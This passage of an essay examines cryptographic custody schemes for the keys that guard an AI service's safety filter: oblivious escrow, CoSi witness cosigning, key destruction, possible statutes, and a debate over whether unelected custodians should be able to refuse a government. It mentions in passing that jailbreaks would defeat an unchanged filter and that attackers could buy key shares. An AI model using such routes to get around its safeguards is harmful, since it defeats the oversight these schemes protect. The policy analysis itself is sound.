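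To recover the key, the owner broadcasts a request with the identifier. Every computer that runs the software logs the request and checks whether it has a matching share. The policy might require holders to wait a week, so that the real owner can broadcast a signed objection if the request is fraudulent. If no objection comes, the holders send their shares. The requester checks the owner's signature on each share and discards any that are corrupt.

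The key survives even if 4,500 holders disappear, and an attacker needs 500 shares to reconstruct it. If 100,000 computers run the software, an attacker choosing them at random must break into about 10,000 to get 500 shares. A prosecutor who wants to subpoena the holders, or a kidnapper who wants to abduct one, has no list of who they are.

In an emergency, the police could ask the holders to ignore the policy. Since they don't know who the holders are, they would have to explain the case and appeal to them publicly, for example on television. Blaze called the danger that enough holders might agree "angry mob cryptanalysis", as opposed to "rubber hose cryptanalysis", which means getting keys by legal or illegal intimidation.

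Blaze wrote that he did not propose the scheme "in complete seriousness" as a general solution. He expected many holders to vanish, make mistakes or disobey. A rich attacker could also advertise for shares. At $1,000 each, the 500 shares needed to recover the key would cost $500,000, and a stranger who doesn't know what a share protects may see no harm in selling it. With no list of holders, the owner cannot replace lost shares. If a fifth of the remaining holders dropped out every year, fewer than 500 would be left after a little more than ten years.

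Oblivious escrow does not suit a gate, because 5,000 strangers cannot judge a chemistry filter. An AI developer might use it for a key that it hopes never to need, such as one that decrypts an archived model without safeguards. If the developer had destroyed every other copy, nobody could recover that model quietly, including the chief executive.

### Signatures that many witnesses have seen

Blaze's scheme makes key recovery public. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, by Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), describes a way to make every use of a signing key public. They worried, among other things, that governments or criminals might force or bribe a software company to send a tampered update to particular users.

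In the CoSi protocol, customers' software requires signatures from the company and from many independent witnesses, whose public keys it already has. Each witness has their own complete key. To avoid contacting thousands of witnesses one by one, the company arranges them in a tree, so that it contacts a few, each of those contacts a few more, and so on.

1. The company announces through the tree that it wants a signature.
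2. Each witness draws a fresh nonce, disguises it, combines it with the disguised nonces from the witnesses below, and passes the result up.
3. The company calculates the challenge from the combined nonces and the file, and sends both down the tree.
4. Each witness computes a response from their own nonce and private key, adds the responses from below, and passes the sum up.

The witnesses' signatures combine into one Schnorr signature, usually under 100 bytes long. A verifier checks it against the product of the witnesses' public keys. If some witnesses are offline, the signature lists them, and the verifier leaves their keys out of the product. Anyone can therefore see who signed, which is impossible with FROST. In tests with simulated delays between distant computers, signing with 8,192 witnesses took slightly over two seconds on average. Collecting the signatures separately became impractical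 beyond about 256 witnesses.

Suppose the accounting company recruits 300 witnesses and its software requires signatures from 200 of them. A prosecutor secretly orders the company and three of its custodians to sign an update that will spy on the shopkeeper. For the software to accept the update, the prosecutor must also either control the keys of 200 witnesses or send them the file, and honest witnesses will publish a record of it. A special update for one customer would probably be a second file with the same version number, which witnesses can also refuse to sign.

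The witnesses need not understand the file. Syta and colleagues argue that their presence deters misuse even if they check very little, because an attacker can no longer act in secret. But someone still has to notice an odd entry in the log and examine the file. If the spying code is in the ordinary monthly update, the log will show nothing unusual, though every customer will have a copy that researchers can study.

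A thorough check, such as rebuilding a program from its source code, can take hours. The designers suggested that a witness who runs out of time could sign anyway, keep checking and raise an alarm later. They also suggested collecting separate signatures for having seen a file and for having checked it. This division would suit an AI developer, which could have two hundred witnesses confirm that they had seen a manifest while the five custodians decided whether to approve it. Anyone who forced three custodians to sign a manifest would then also have to show it to the witnesses.

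Witnesses have to be online when the company signs, so the method works best for releases that come out at intervals. The group also cannot be open to everyone, because an attacker could join 200 times under different names. Whoever chooses the witnesses therefore has some of the power that the scheme is supposed to spread.

Bryan Ford, who helped design CoSi, applied it to Apple's dispute with the FBI over the San Bernardino iPhone. In Princeton CITP's *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency*, he argued that even if Apple won in court, its customers would still have reason to fear secret signing, and that every organisation that releases software faces the same suspicion.

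Browser makers are now testing a related idea for website certificates, the signed files that tell a browser which public key belongs to a site. In the new design, an issuer enters a certificate in a log, then collects extra signatures from witnesses and from organisations that copy the log, according to slides on transparency.dev. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) announced Chrome's programme in February. In *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, Clements (2026) said that Chrome would take applications from July for cosigners used only in testing, so the design is still some way from protecting ordinary users.

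### Destroying the key

Nobody can force a custodian to use a key that no longer exists. Apple relied on this for its backups of customers' saved passwords. Only the customer's passcode opens a backup, and passcodes are short, so HSMs allow ten guesses and then destroy the record. The limit is part of the HSMs' internal program, and changing that program required administrator smart cards. Apple says it has destroyed the cards, so it cannot obey an order to allow investigators more guesses on those HSMs.

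Apple could do this because, if those HSMs fail, it can set up new ones and ask customers to make new backups. Its phones, however, still accept updates that Apple signs, and an update could presumably send future backups to HSMs with a looser limit. Adi Shamir, the inventor of secret sharing, criticised this kind of gap during the San Bernardino dispute. As quoted in *Federighi and Cryptographers on FBI vs. Apple*, he said that Apple had tried to make itself unable to help but had left a loophole that it should close.

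An AI developer could destroy the keys that approve its manifests, and the loader would then run the current release for as long as the hardware lasted. This would stop anyone from loosening the filter, but also from repairing it when it crashed or replacing the model with a better one. New jailbreaks would soon get past the unchanged filter. Most developers would then remove the loader within months. If the manifest had an expiry date, the service would shut down on that date.

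Destroying the key to one narrow power would be more practical. For example, the developer might have a key that lets it exempt individual customers from the filter. After destroying it, the developer could still update the service for everyone but could not quietly make an exception for one ministry. The loader would have to have no way to create a new exemption key, and the custodians would have to watch for an update that added that ability. Staff should destroy every copy of the key in front of witnesses.

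### What a statute could add

A contract binds only those who sign it, and a court may override it. Legislators could give custodians four further protections, though no country appears to have a law that combines all four.

If three custodians reject a repair and a customer's payroll fails, the customer might sue them. A statute could give custodians immunity from such claims if they read the evidence and recorded honest reasons for refusing. The immunity should not cover bribery or neglect. Customers would be worse off because they could claim only against the company.

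**Privilege over shares.** A legal privilege could stop courts from demanding a custodian's share of a key, much as lawyers' privilege protects their clients' confidences. Without limits, any fraudster could put his accounts beyond the courts' reach by giving five friends a share each. The privilege should therefore apply only to registered arrangements, and perhaps only to signing keys, which British law already exempts from disclosure demands.

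A law could require custodians and developers to notify the public within, say, 30 days of receiving an order to surrender a key share or sign a release. A judge could extend the period but would have to set an end date. This would serve the same purpose as a warrant canary without the canary's legal uncertainty. Because an announcement could warn a suspect, the duty should cover orders that affect a product's safeguards but not requests for one customer's records.

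**A ban on weakening a safeguard without approval** would do the most, because it would bind a developer that removed the loader and anyone who bought the model. Regulators would need the power to inspect servers. The law could avoid defining "weakening" by requiring approval for every change outside a published list, as the gate does. If too few custodians remained to act, a court would have to appoint temporary ones.

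A statute protects custodians only in the country that passes it, and a later legislature can repeal it. The statute may also exempt the government's own armed forces from the start, as technology laws often do.

### Should unelected keyholders be able to refuse a government?

One objection to independent custody is that unelected custodians should not be able to defy a lawful government, and that immunity would make their position harder to defend. Suppose an elected government wants hospital researchers to have a chatbot that answers detailed questions about a virus during an epidemic. Parliament has passed a law and a judge has found the request lawful. Three custodians, whom a company chose and no voter can dismiss, refuse because they think the release is too dangerous. If they are wrong, people may die, and nobody can hold the custodians responsible.

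Supporters of custody reply that keyholders only delay a decision and bring it into the open, which gives courts, journalists and voters time to respond. A government that can change a safeguard instantly and secretly can do so for bad reasons as easily as for good ones. Bellare and Goldwasser (1996), in *Verifiable Partial Key Escrow*, similarly warned that if a trustworthy government holds citizens' keys, an untrustworthy successor could recover them all at once.

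This reply is sound only if the delay ends. The chatbot's custodians can refuse a release for as long as they like, which gives them a veto, and there is a strong objection to that. A statute could turn the veto into a delay by letting a public court order or a vote in parliament override a refusal after 14 days. The custodians would publish their reasons in that time, and the loader would then accept the order or vote in place of their signatures. They could delay a government that was determined and willing to act openly, but not block it, and that is probably the most power a democracy would or should allow them.

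Because fourteen days is a long time in an epidemic, the statute could allow a quicker release to named laboratories, with the public version unchanged. Legislators could also answer part of the complaint about appointment by having a parliamentary committee confirm the custodians, although the committee might favour people who would never refuse the government.
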